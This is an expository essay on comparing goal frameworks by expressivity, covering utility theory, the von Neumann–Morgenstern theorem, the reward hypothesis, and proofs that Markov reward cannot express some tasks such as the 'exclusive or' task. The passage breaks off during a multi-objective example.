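# Comparing theories of goals by what they can express, and the limits of the method

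## What it means for a framework to express a behaviour

Researchers who study agency write goals in different notations. Economists use utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error, use rewards, which assign a number to each step. Others use preference orderings, automata or logical formulas. Each of these is a framework, a formal way of stating an objective. One way to compare frameworks is by their expressivity, the range of behaviours each can represent.

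The comparisons are mathematical, but people draw conclusions about machines from them. Suppose a theorem shows that every rational agent acts as if it were maximising utility. Does it follow that an AI system that orders stock for a warehouse wants something? Does anything follow about the orders it will place tomorrow?

Representation theorems are close to this one. A representation theorem proves that an agent's preferences meet certain axioms exactly when the agent acts as if it maximised a certain quantity, usually expected utility. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Expected value in money works the same way, so a fair-coin bet that wins £10 or loses £4 has an expected value of £3. Yudkowsky (2019), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, connects violating the axioms to harming one's own interests. Someone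 whose preferences among pizza toppings are circular will pay for a series of swaps that ends with the topping they started with, and of anyone who avoids such mistakes "we can view you as having coherence property Y". Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the argument about AI that grew from this idea. On this argument, developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, competent systems will not let others take their resources through a series of trades, and so these systems will act as if they maximised expected utility. Bales thinks the argument fails, in part because its conclusion would predict nothing until someone restricts which utility functions the systems could have. To judge that objection, one has to know what "act as if" and "represent" mean.

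### Environments, policies and reward

Most expressivity results concern a simple model of an agent and its surroundings. The world is always in one of finitely many states. At each step the agent takes an action and the world moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The states, actions and probabilities, together with a rule for choosing the first state, make up an environment. Adding a reward for each step and a discount factor gives a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

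A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies always choose the same action in a given state. Others choose partly at random, and some depend on the history, which is the sequence of states and actions so far. A trajectory is the whole infinite sequence. For these results, an agent's behaviour is its policy, which includes what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Two policies can therefore produce the same trajectory every time and still be different behaviours, because they choose different actions in a state that neither reaches.

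Markov reward is a number for each step that depends only on the latest state, action and next state. To score a trajectory, one adds up its rewards and shrinks the later ones:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the reward for the first step, R₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10. A policy's value is the average of G over the trajectories it may produce.

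A reward function and a discount factor together rank all the policies in an environment, with ties allowed. Many other devices would also do this, so Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, split the decision process into the environment and a second part, which can be anything that ranks policies.

### The two-state cycle

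An environment with only two states, A and B, can illustrate most of the issues. A fair coin flip determines the starting state, and the states then alternate whatever the agent does. In each state, the agent chooses left or right. Subramani and colleagues use this environment to adapt a proof from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021).

If the agent's choice depends only on the state and never on chance, there are four policies. The last column of the table shows their values under a sample reward function that gives a reward of 1 for each choice of left and 0 for each choice of right.

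| Policy | Choice in A | Choice in B | Value when left pays 1 (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | left | left | 10 |
| LR | left | right | 5 |
| RL | right | left | 5 |
| RR | right | right | 0 |

The agent's choices never affect which state comes next, and the coin makes A and B equally likely at every step. A policy's value is therefore the reward for its choice in A plus the reward for its choice in B, divided by 2(1 − γ). LR and RL look much alike from outside because both switch between left and right forever. They differ only in which action they take in each state.

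### How one framework outranks another

Take a framework X and an environment E. By varying the objective within X (trying every reward function and discount factor, say) one obtains a collection of policy orderings, which Subramani and colleagues write as Ord_X(E). Their expressivity relation compares these collections:

X is at least as expressive as Y if and only if, for every environment E, Ord_X(E) contains everything in Ord_Y(E).

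X is at least as expressive as Y if, in every environment, X can produce every policy ordering that Y can. This is a demanding standard, because one environment where Y can produce an ordering that X cannot is enough to refute the claim, however contrived the case. The relation doesn't measure how often such cases come up or whether anyone would want them.

In another respect, the standard is lenient, because it lets the designer pick a new objective for each environment. Abel and colleagues proved that Markov reward can express some tasks in each of several environments separately, even though no single reward function expresses such a task in all of them. This matters if a goal is something an agent carries from one environment to another, since an agent that needs a new reward function in each environment does not have a goal in that sense.

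The relation is transitive, so it yields a ranking, but only a partial one, because two frameworks can each express something the other cannot. Discounted Markov reward and limit-average reward are an example. Limit-average reward scores a policy by its average reward per step in the long run.

Suppose two routes lead from the start to the same final state, where the agent then stays forever, and a designer prefers the upper route. With discounted reward, the designer can express this preference by giving a reward of 1 for the upper route's first step and 0 for everything else. Limit-average reward cannot express it, because the first few steps have no effect on an average over infinitely many steps.

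Suppose the agent can stay where it is or leave for good, and each policy leaves with a fixed probability at each step. With any probability above zero, the agent is certain to leave eventually, so its long-run average reward is that of the place where it ends up. Limit-average reward can therefore rank "never leave" above all the other policies and rank the others equally. Discounted reward cannot produce this ranking, because its values change continuously as the probability of leaving approaches zero, so they cannot be equal for every positive probability and higher at zero.

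Neither framework is more expressive than the other. Subramani and colleagues determined how expressiveness compares in all 289 ordered pairs of 17 frameworks, including each framework paired with itself.

### Best policies, acceptable sets and orderings

Under the relation just defined, a framework must reproduce whole orderings. A designer might require less, at minimum that the right policy rank first. Markov reward can meet this requirement in the cycle, since rewarding left in A and right in B makes LR the single best policy.

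Abel and colleagues think that naming the best policy specifies too little about a task. They consider a small grid in which one square is the goal and another is on fire. An agent that walks straight into the fire and one that never leaves the start both fall short of the best policy, so a task defined only as "reach the goal as quickly as possible" does not distinguish between them, even though a designer would care a good deal about the difference.

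An acceptable set is a richer kind of task that divides policies into good and bad. The requirements for expressing one depend on how strict the standard is. Suppose that LL, LR and RL are acceptable in the cycle and RR is not. On the strict standard, which Abel and colleagues treat as the main one, the acceptable policies must all tie for best. If LL ties with LR, then left and right must give the same reward in B, and if LL ties with RL, they must give the same reward in A. But then RR ties with the rest, so the reward function doesn't exclude it. On the looser standard, the good policies need only beat the bad one, and the reward function in the table meets this standard, with values of 10, 5, 5 and 0.

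A full ordering asks for most, because it also fixes how the acceptable policies compare with one another, and the unacceptable ones likewise. The three demands differ in size even in so small a world. With four policies there are 4 ways to name a single best one, 15 ways to choose a non-empty acceptable set, and 75 ways to order them all with ties allowed. (One can also order trajectories instead of policies, which Abel and colleagues treat as a separate kind of task.)

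Subramani and colleagues chose orderings because they are the finest of these tests, so any difference between frameworks that shows up with acceptable sets will also show up with orderings. They also chose them because training often stops short of the best policy, and an objective that ranks the imperfect policies correctly is then more likely to give useful guidance. This reasoning seems right for someone choosing an objective to train on, but a framework can fail the ordering test over a distinction that nobody cares about, such as which of two very bad policies is worse.

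### Stating, describing and having a goal

"This framework can express that goal" has at least three readings, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Saying that a framework expresses a behaviour may mean that someone can state the goal in the framework. Abel and colleagues present this designer's problem through two characters: Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent who maximises whatever reward Alice gives him. Expressivity concerns how Alice can convey the task through rewards, which is a separate question from what the task is. The analysis deliberately sets aside how reward shapes Bob's learning, so a proof that Alice can state her task is no evidence that a system trained on her reward will end up pursuing it.

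Expressing a behaviour may also mean describing it, in the sense that the agent's policy is the one that would do best under some objective of the given kind. Bales separates the claim that an AI system contains an explicit utility function and calculates with it from the weaker claim that the system acts as if it did, however it works internally. Representation theorems establish only the weaker claim, because the preferences they start from are, on Bales's reading, dispositions to choose one thing over another.

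Finally, it may mean that the system represents the goal internally. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats goals as inner representations that control behaviour and combine with one another and with what the agent knows. Psychologists test for this with reward devaluation. An experimenter teaches a rat where the water is in a maze and then moves the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, that is evidence of a goal, whereas a rat that keeps running there has a habit.

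We can test the cycle in a similar way. Suppose going left lights a lamp in both states, and two machines always go left. One has a stuck lever. The other predicts which action will light the lamp and takes it. A designer can state the goal "light the lamp" by giving a reward of 1 for going left, and that reward function describes both machines equally well, since both follow LL. If someone rewires the lamp so that going right lights it, the machine that predicts will go right and the stuck one will keep going left.

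Bales remarks that, for prediction, it makes no difference whether a system calculates expected utilities or only acts as if it did. That is true if one has a description of everything the system would do, including in new circumstances, but nobody has such a description of an AI system. An observer sees only part of its policy, and two objectives that imply the same behaviour in that part can imply different behaviour everywhere else. A guess about the mechanism may therefore be the best way to predict what the system will do next.

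Expressivity results also don't capture some differences between goals that affect how people think. In an example from Abel and Ho, eating out less and cooking at home more favour nearly the same behaviour, but the second goal is easier to plan from because one can start by thinking of a dish.

### Three views of the results

People who accept all the theorems still disagree about what they imply. One view is that utility and reward can express any genuine goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defends a version of this view. It proves that Markov reward can represent a preference exactly when the preference obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which govern choices between gambles, and one further axiom about time. It responds to awkward cases in two-state environments by starting from preferences over sequences of states and actions and deriving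 preferences over policies from them. A second view is that frameworks really do differ in which goals they can express. Abel and colleagues and Subramani and colleagues give small, fully specified tasks that can be stated in one framework but not in another. A designer who has chosen the wrong framework cannot convey the task with any setting of it. A third view is that representability is trivial, because some utility function fits anything an agent might do, and even fits the behaviour of a stuck lever. This view concerns describing behaviour, whereas the other two mainly concern stating goals.

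## The case that utility and reward can express every rational goal

The standard argument for this view starts from preferences between gambles, because a ranking of outcomes leaves many decisions open (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*). Suppose a customer would rather receive a parcel today than tomorrow, and tomorrow rather than never. One courier will certainly deliver tomorrow, and another is equally likely to deliver today or lose the parcel. The ranking doesn't settle which courier the customer should choose, because it doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles are consistent in four ways, one can give every outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the gamble with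 the higher average.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery gives each outcome a probability. L ≿ M means the agent likes lottery L at least as much as M, and L ~ M means it likes them equally. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N is a lottery that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise.

| Axiom | Requirement | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any L and M, L ≿ M or M ≿ L | Having no view about some pair of lotteries |
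| Transitivity | If L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N | Preferring things in a circle |
| Independence | L ≿ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N, for any N and any p strictly between 0 and 1 | Letting something common to both options change the choice |
| Continuity | If L ≿ M ≿ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ~ M for some p | Treating one outcome as infinitely better or worse than another |

Completeness requires a person to rank any two options, though the ranking can be a tie, as when someone is equally happy with an apple or a banana. Some philosophers think people have no such ranking between justice and mercy.

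In the usual argument for independence, someone has already tossed the coin and hidden the result. If it landed heads, the agent gets N whatever it chooses. Its choice matters only if the coin landed tails, in which case it is choosing between L and M. People's choices don't always follow this reasoning, most famously in the Allais paradox.

A customer violates continuity if they would prefer to have the parcel today rather than tomorrow but would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk of losing it to get it sooner. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that a similar theorem holds without this axiom, but with a list of rewards in order of priority instead of a single number.

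The theorem is that a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function u ranks lotteries the same way and gives each lottery its expected utility:

u(p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The proof constructs u by comparing each outcome with gambles between the best and worst outcomes. Delivery today, the best outcome, gets a utility of 1, and a lost parcel, the worst, gets 0. Continuity implies that the customer finds some gamble between these two exactly as good as certain delivery tomorrow. If that gamble has a 90% chance of delivery today, delivery tomorrow has a utility of 0.9.

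Suppose the customer is choosing between two couriers. Courier A delivers today with probability 60%, delivers tomorrow with probability 30%, and loses the parcel 10% of the time. Courier B's figures are 10%, 88% and 2%. By independence, we can replace "tomorrow" in each lottery with the gamble the customer likes equally, a 90% chance of delivery today and a 10% chance of a lost parcel, and the customer will like the lottery just as much. Courier A then amounts to an 87% chance of delivery today (0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9) and courier B to an 89.2% chance (0.1 + 0.88 × 0.9), with a lost parcel otherwise. Independence also implies that a higher chance of the best outcome is always preferable, so the customer prefers B. These percentages are the couriers' expected utilities.

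The only arbitrary choices in this construction were the 1 and the 0. Someone who chose 100 and 50 instead would give delivery tomorrow a utility of 95, and courier B would still have the higher expected utility, 94.6 to 93.5. Utility is therefore unique up to its scale and zero point, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Abel and Ho conclude that a particular value, such as 4.3, means nothing outside the preferences it helps to represent. Other changes to the utilities can change which courier is preferred. Squaring the original utilities gives 1, 0.81 and 0, which keeps the outcomes in the same order but puts courier A ahead.

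Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, proves the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proofs cover the existence and uniqueness of the utility function for any finite set of outcomes. Since the axioms provably imply expected utility, critics of the view have to dispute the axioms or what people infer from the theorem.

### Sutton's reward hypothesis

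A utility function can give each whole trajectory its own number. A reward function scores single steps, and the trajectory's number has to be built up from those scores, so the claim that reward can express every goal is stronger than the same claim about utility. This claim is called the reward hypothesis, and Abel and colleagues credit it to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, two reinforcement learning researchers. In Sutton's version, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", which is the reward.

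Almost every phrase in this hypothesis is ambiguous. If a goal is just one policy that a designer wants, the hypothesis is trivially true because, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, a reward can give +1 for each action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. If a goal can be any ranking of policies, the hypothesis is false because Markov rewards cannot express some rankings, including natural ones that *The Reward Hypothesis is False* draws from tasks with risk or several objectives. "Cumulative sum" could mean a plain total, a discounted total or an average per step. "Received" could mean that the agent can work out the reward from what it observes, or that someone outside supplies it.

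### Goals as preferences over histories

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives each phrase in the hypothesis a precise meaning and then determines exactly which goals the hypothesis holds for. The agent repeatedly receives an observation and takes an action. Each observation-action pair is a transition, and a history is a finite, possibly empty sequence of transitions. A goal is a preference relation over probability distributions over histories.

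This definition doesn't depend on the environment, which only limits the histories the agent can bring about. A reward function that represents the goal therefore represents it in every environment with the same observations and actions. This is a stricter standard than the expressivity relation of Subramani and colleagues, under which a designer can choose a new reward function for each environment.

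Two assumptions connect these preferences to policies. Let Dₙ(π) be the distribution over histories of length n that policy π produces in a given environment. The first assumption is:

π₁ ≿ π₂ if and only if there is some N such that Dₙ(π₁) ≿ Dₙ(π₂) for every n ≥ N

A better policy may have worse histories for a long time, provided they eventually become at least as good as the other policy's and stay that way. The second assumption applies the same test to reward. Let Vₙ(π) be the expected discounted reward from the first n steps. Then π₁ is at least as good as π₂ in terms of reward if and only if Vₙ(π₁) ≥ Vₙ(π₂) for every n from some point on.

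Abel and Ho describe this way of comparing policies as one choice among several. It can leave two policies unranked even though the agent can compare any two histories. For example, if one policy's total reward runs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while another's runs 0, 1, 0, 1, neither stays ahead. Policies that always produce the same histories must also tie. So if a designer cares what an agent would do in a state it never reaches, that preference is not a goal on this definition, and it does not count as a goal that reward fails to capture.

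### The fifth axiom

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to give every history a utility. The reward for a transition can then be defined as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. Adding up these rewards gives back the utility of the whole history. But this reward may depend on everything that came before the transition, so computing it may require a complete memory of the past. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition, requires a further axiom.

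The axiom has to compare strengths of preference without mentioning numbers. Suppose an agent prefers A to B by exactly as much as it prefers C to D. In terms of utility, u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), so u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). The agent must then be indifferent between a fair coin flip over A and D and one over B and C, and this indifference is a fact about its preferences alone. Changing the odds of the coin can express that one preference is half as strong as another, or any other multiple.

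Write t·A for transition t followed by A, where A is a distribution over histories. Temporal γ-indifference requires that, for every transition t and all A and B,

k(t·A) + (1 − k)B ~ k(t·B) + (1 − k)A, where k = 1/(1 + γ(t))

The discount γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may differ between transitions. In effect, the axiom requires that putting t in front of A and B multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by γ(t). If γ(t) is 1, then k is one half, and the agent does not mind which of two equally likely histories has t put in front of it, even if the agent likes one of them far more.

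To check that discounted reward satisfies the axiom, substitute u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). Since 1 − k equals kγ(t), the left side has a utility of

k(r(t) + γ(t)u(A)) + kγ(t)u(B) = k(r(t) + γ(t)u(A) + γ(t)u(B))

Swapping A and B turns the left side into the right side and leaves this expression unchanged, so the two sides are equally good. For the converse, let B be the empty history and set its utility to 0. The axiom then reduces to u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), which is the formula for discounted reward if we call u(t) the reward r(t).

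A preference relation over distributions of histories therefore satisfies the five axioms if and only if there are a reward function r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h, where u is a utility function for the preferences. The rewards are unique up to scale. Their zero point is no longer free, because the empty history has a utility of 0. With no discounting, for instance, paying an extra 1 for every step would make long histories look better than short ones.

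The proof also suggests how to find the numbers. The paper gives an efficient algorithm that calibrates histories of one or two steps against the best and worst of them. The discount for a transition comes from comparing doing it twice with doing it once. If u(t) is 4 and u(t·t) is 6, the second time added half as much as the first, so γ(t) is 0.5. (This doesn't work for a transition with a reward of zero.)

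The fifth axiom forbids preferences that depend on past events that the state doesn't record. For example, someone who wants a different dinner on each of two nights prefers soup after fish and fish after soup. No reward function for single dinners can represent this, because it would have to give each dish a higher reward than the other. The usual fix, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also suggest, is to include more of the past in the state. If the state records yesterday's dinner, the reward can depend on it.

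### Letting the discount vary

The theorem covers so many goals largely because it allows a different discount for each transition. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of −1 for each step of driving and 10 for a delivery, and nothing after the delivery matters. Let γ be 0.9 for driving and 0 for delivering. A history with one step of driving, then a delivery, then anything else has a utility of −1 + 0.9 × 10, or 8. With a constant discount of 0.9, any driving after the delivery would still lower the utility.

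A constant discount below 1 gives ordinary discounted reward. With a constant discount of 1, a policy with a higher long-run average eventually has a higher total and keeps it, so comparing totals agrees with limit-average reward whenever the averages differ. When the averages are equal, the totals may still rank one policy above the other, which limit-average reward cannot do.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) introduced the argument for a variable discount. In its example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Pitis also assigns values to several routes that switch paths. These values don't seem irrational, but no reward function with a fixed discount and one state per path can reproduce them. With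 a discount of 0.9, rewards that give the best routes their assigned values make staying on the high path worse than staying on the middle one.

Pitis starts with preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy, and adds three axioms to the usual four. Actions the agent never gets to take must not matter, preferences between plans must stay the same just before and just after an action, and what happens in the very distant future must make almost no difference. These axioms lead to a reward plus a multiplier on future value, which may exceed 1 in places, provided there is discounting in the long run. Earlier economists had ruled out multipliers above 1 by imagining an agent that repeats one step forever. Pitis replies that an agent need not have preferences about impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which a player makes the same pawn move over and over.

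A fixed discount can still identify the best policy. Pitis proves that for any preferences that satisfy the seven axioms and have a best policy, and for any fixed discount, some reward function gives that policy its correct value and ranks it first. That reward function may still rank worse policies in the wrong order, so the result helps little if training stops before it reaches the best one.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need only one extra axiom, memorylessness, which requires that a preference between two futures stay the same whatever came before. This axiom gives each transition a reward and a positive multiplier. A stronger axiom, additivity, makes every multiplier 1, so that utility is a plain sum of rewards. Path-obliviousness is stronger still, and under it only the starting and final states count. It suits chess or tennis, where only the result matters, but not gymnastics or diving.

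| Source | What the agent compares | Axioms beyond the usual four | Multiplier on later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Pairs of a state and a policy | Three | Any positive number, with discounting in the long run |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over finite trajectories | Memorylessness | Any positive number |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over finite trajectories | Additivity | Always 1 |
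| *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* | Distributions over histories | Temporal γ-indifference | From 0 to 1 |

Unlike memorylessness, temporal γ-indifference allows a multiplier of 0, which can end an episode, but it rules out multipliers above 1, which memorylessness allows.

### Reward as an explanation of intelligence

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward can express all goals, then we could build AI by building an agent that is good enough at maximising reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) go further and propose that intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception, language and social intelligence, arise because they help an agent to maximise reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness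 might learn to persuade children to make less mess.

"Reward is Enough", which Sutton co-wrote, keeps its proposal separate from the reward hypothesis. It grants that a designer can encode any behaviour by choosing a reward to induce it. It claims that one simple reward, in a rich enough environment, will bring out many abilities that nobody rewarded individually. Its main example is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game of Go and −1 for losing, and discovered new opening sequences. This is a conjecture about learning that no representation theorem could establish, because reward might be able to express every goal and still be a poor way to produce intelligence.

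TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the proposal almost meaninglessly vague, while Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that maximising reward explains learning, language or social intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that reward can explain some abilities but object to reducing it to a single number. Animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and social contact, and they must respond to pain at once but can put up with hunger for a while. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can also adapt faster when their relative importance changes. Even if a single reward could produce general intelligence, Vamplew and colleagues think the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would be too high.

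Part of their argument is mathematical. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. Any weighted average of the objectives gives the better of the first two options at least 5 and the balanced third option only 4, so no choice of weights will select the balanced option.

This limits weighted sums, but not utility. An agent whose utility is the lower of the two scores would choose (4, 4), and its preferences between lotteries could satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The difficulty returns when that utility has to be a sum of rewards for single steps, because the value of a step then depends on the scores so far. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case with strict priorities, where no amount of one objective makes up for any loss of another. These priorities violate the continuity axiom, so no single number can represent them.

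### An objection from evolution

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the field. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) accepts the theorem but argues that living things break two of its axioms. Hamidi and Deacon argue that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms for different niches, and there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are better. They argue that independence fails because animals often pursue a goal within limits, such as gathering as much food as possible while keeping average risk below a certain level. Mixing a plan that is too risky with a safe one can bring the average risk within the limit, and this can reverse the animal's preference between the risky plan and another.

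The completeness argument against the theorem seems weak, since evolution is not obviously an agent that compares anything. The independence argument is better. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* replies that what counts as a good continuation of a history should not depend on pasts that never happened. A forager with a budget for average risk violates this, because whether it may take a chance today depends on how safe it would have been if an earlier coin had landed the other way. That looks odd for a lone animal, but less odd for a company that caps the accident rate across a thousand delivery robots, since some of the other robots actually get the other outcome.

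### What "if and only if" means here

According to the theorem about reward, some reward function and discount represent a preference relation if and only if the relation satisfies all five axioms. A relation that violates an axiom cannot be represented over all histories, but a reward function may still rank the policies correctly in a particular environment if the violation involves only histories that never occur there.

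Neither direction of the theorem implies that any agent, whether a squirrel, a person or a warehouse system, has preferences that satisfy the axioms. Experiments in which people choose inconsistently don't refute the theorem. Someone may have a goal that satisfies all five axioms but pursue it badly.

How much the theorem supports the claim that reward can express every rational goal depends on what "rational" means. If it means satisfying the axioms, the claim is true by definition. If it means something like not acting against one's own interests, the claim needs an argument that this requires all five axioms. There are well-known arguments for the original four, but the fifth is much harder to defend, because it isn't irrational to want fish one night and soup the next.

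## The case that frameworks differ in the goals they can express

Like wanting a different dinner each night, wanting to stay on one side of the road is a sensible goal that breaks the fifth axiom. Suppose A and B in the two-state cycle are two stretches of road, and the agent drives on the left or the right in each. The designer doesn't mind which side the agent uses as long as it never switches, so LL and RR are acceptable and LR and RL are not. No Markov reward function can express this task.

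### The "exclusive or" proof

A policy's value in the cycle is the sum of a part from A and a part from B. Let r(A, left) be the reward for choosing left in A, and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are:

V(LL) = 5r(A, left) + 5r(B, left)

V(RR) = 5r(A, right) + 5r(B, right)

V(LR) = 5r(A, left) + 5r(B, right)

V(RL) = 5r(A, right) + 5r(B, left)

The first two lines together contain each of the four rewards once, and so do the last two. Therefore, whatever the rewards are,

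V(LR) + V(RL) = V(LL) + V(RR)

If LL and RR both beat LR and RL, the right side of the equation is larger than the left, which is impossible. The equation also rules out the opposite task, in which the agent must choose left in one state and right in the other, perhaps to wear out both sides of a machine evenly. Abel and colleagues use this task and compare it to the logical function "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

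The equation also rules out many other orderings in the cycle. The ordering depends only on how much more reward left gives than right in A and how much more it gives in B. The possible signs and sizes of these two differences give the following counts.

| What the designer specifies | Possible tasks | Tasks that Markov reward can express |
|---|---|---|
| A single best policy | 4 | 4 |
| An acceptable set whose members must beat the rest | 15 | 13 |
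| An acceptable set whose members must also tie | 15 | 9 |
| A full ordering, with ties allowed | 75 | 17 |

Changing the discount factor or how actions lead from state to state doesn't help. In any Markov decision process, one can improve a policy that isn't the best by changing what it does in a single state. A single change turns either LL or RR into LR or RL. If LL and RR both beat LR and RL, no single change would improve either, so both would have to be best. But then left and right would both be best choices in both states, so LR and RL would be best too.

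Abel and colleagues consider three types of task: acceptable sets, orderings of policies and orderings of trajectories of a fixed length. With an ordering of trajectories, a designer can say that the agent should reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reach a halfway point in under twenty. They prove that for each type there is some environment and some task that no Markov reward function can express. The proof needs only one example per type, and "exclusive or" works for all three. In a larger example, an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and its task is to always move in the same direction.

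Another of their examples is less troubling. A designer might accept one policy and reject another that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. Reward can't distinguish between the two policies, but few designers would want it to.

As with the dinners, one reply is to put more into the state. If the state records which side the agent last drove on, the designer can give a reward of 1 for each step on the same side as the step before. Abel and colleagues don't dispute this, but they treat the states as given. They also doubt that an agent can reasonably learn from rewards based on the whole history, since the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length. The theorem therefore limits what a reward function can do with a particular description of the state, and a designer can escape that limit only by improving the description.

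### Finding a reward function or showing that none exists

Some tasks have no suitable reward function. For each type of task, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either produces a suitable reward function or correctly reports that there is none.

The algorithms work because a policy's value is linear in the rewards. For each state and action, one can compute the expected number of times the policy takes that action there, counting later visits for less. In the cycle this number is 5 for each choice the policy makes. The policy's value is the sum of each of these numbers times the corresponding reward, so the requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of such inequalities, can then find rewards that satisfy all the requirements, if any exist.

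For the road task, the program looks for rewards that satisfy three conditions with the largest possible margin ε:

V(LL) = V(RR), V(LL) ≥ V(LR) + ε, V(LL) ≥ V(RL) + ε

Adding the two inequalities gives 2V(LL) ≥ V(LR) + V(RL) + 2ε. By the equation above, V(LR) + V(RL) equals V(LL) + V(RR), which is 2V(LL). So ε can't be positive, and the algorithm reports that no reward function exists.

Comparing the acceptable policies with every other policy would take too long in a bigger environment, since ten states and four actions already give more than a million deterministic policies. The algorithm instead compares acceptable policies only with their unacceptable neighbours, which differ from them in one state. In this example, each policy has 30 neighbours. These comparisons are enough because any unacceptable policy can be turned into the best policy, which is acceptable, through a series of improvements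 that each change the action in one state. The last unacceptable policy in the series is a neighbour of an acceptable one. If the acceptable policies beat that neighbour, they also beat the policy at the start of the series.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the task, but the task can be huge, since a complete ordering of a million policies is a very long input. The result also assumes that rewards can be any number. If the designer must choose rewards from a short list, such as 0 and 1, Abel and colleagues prove that the problem for orderings is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm.

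### How common inexpressible tasks are

To see whether such tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues generated acceptable sets at random and ran the algorithm on them. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions. They drew 200 sets for each setting and varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the size of the set, the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. Larger sets and sets of very different policies were harder to express. Reward could express more sets when the acceptable policies only had to score higher than the others than when they also had to score the same as each other.

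Suppose every policy visits every state, and the designer wants exactly two policies to tie for best. Reward can express this only if the two differ in exactly one state. If they differ in two or more, a policy that copies one of them in some of those states and the other in the rest also ties for best. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, and each differs in exactly one state from 8 of the other 80, so reward can express only 10% of pairs.

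But designers don't choose tasks at random. Many ordinary tasks amount to a list of permitted actions for each state, and reward can always express these by assigning 0 to a permitted action and −1 to any other. The experiment is good evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived exceptions, but it is weak evidence about how often a designer will want one.

A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from the rewards that the algorithm produces. The agent moved around the small grid with a goal square and a fire square, slipping sideways on 35% of its moves. The acceptable set contained two very cautious policies. Near the fire, both aim at right angles to the direction of progress and rely on slipping to get past. Abel and colleagues trained an agent for 250 short episodes with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each state, and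 repeated this 50 times. With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. This is a fair demonstration that the usual reward expresses a different task. The designed reward is less impressive as a way to speed up learning, because the designer had to know the right policies beforehand.

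### Several objectives, risk and possibility

"Exclusive or" is a puzzle-like task, but Markov reward also fails to express some more familiar goals. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that each of these three kinds includes tasks that Markov reward cannot express. Subramani and colleagues build on this result. Small examples are enough to show why Markov reward fails.

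The first example is a multi-objective task. An agent chooses once between a trip that brings back 10 units of food and a trip that brings back 10 units of water. The designer wants to maximize the lower of the two average amounts. An agent that chooses by flipping a coin averages 5 units of each, while one that always makes the same trip averages 0 units of either food or water, so the coin flip should rank first. With Markov reward, the value of flipping the coin is halfway between the values of the two trips, so it can't be higher than both.

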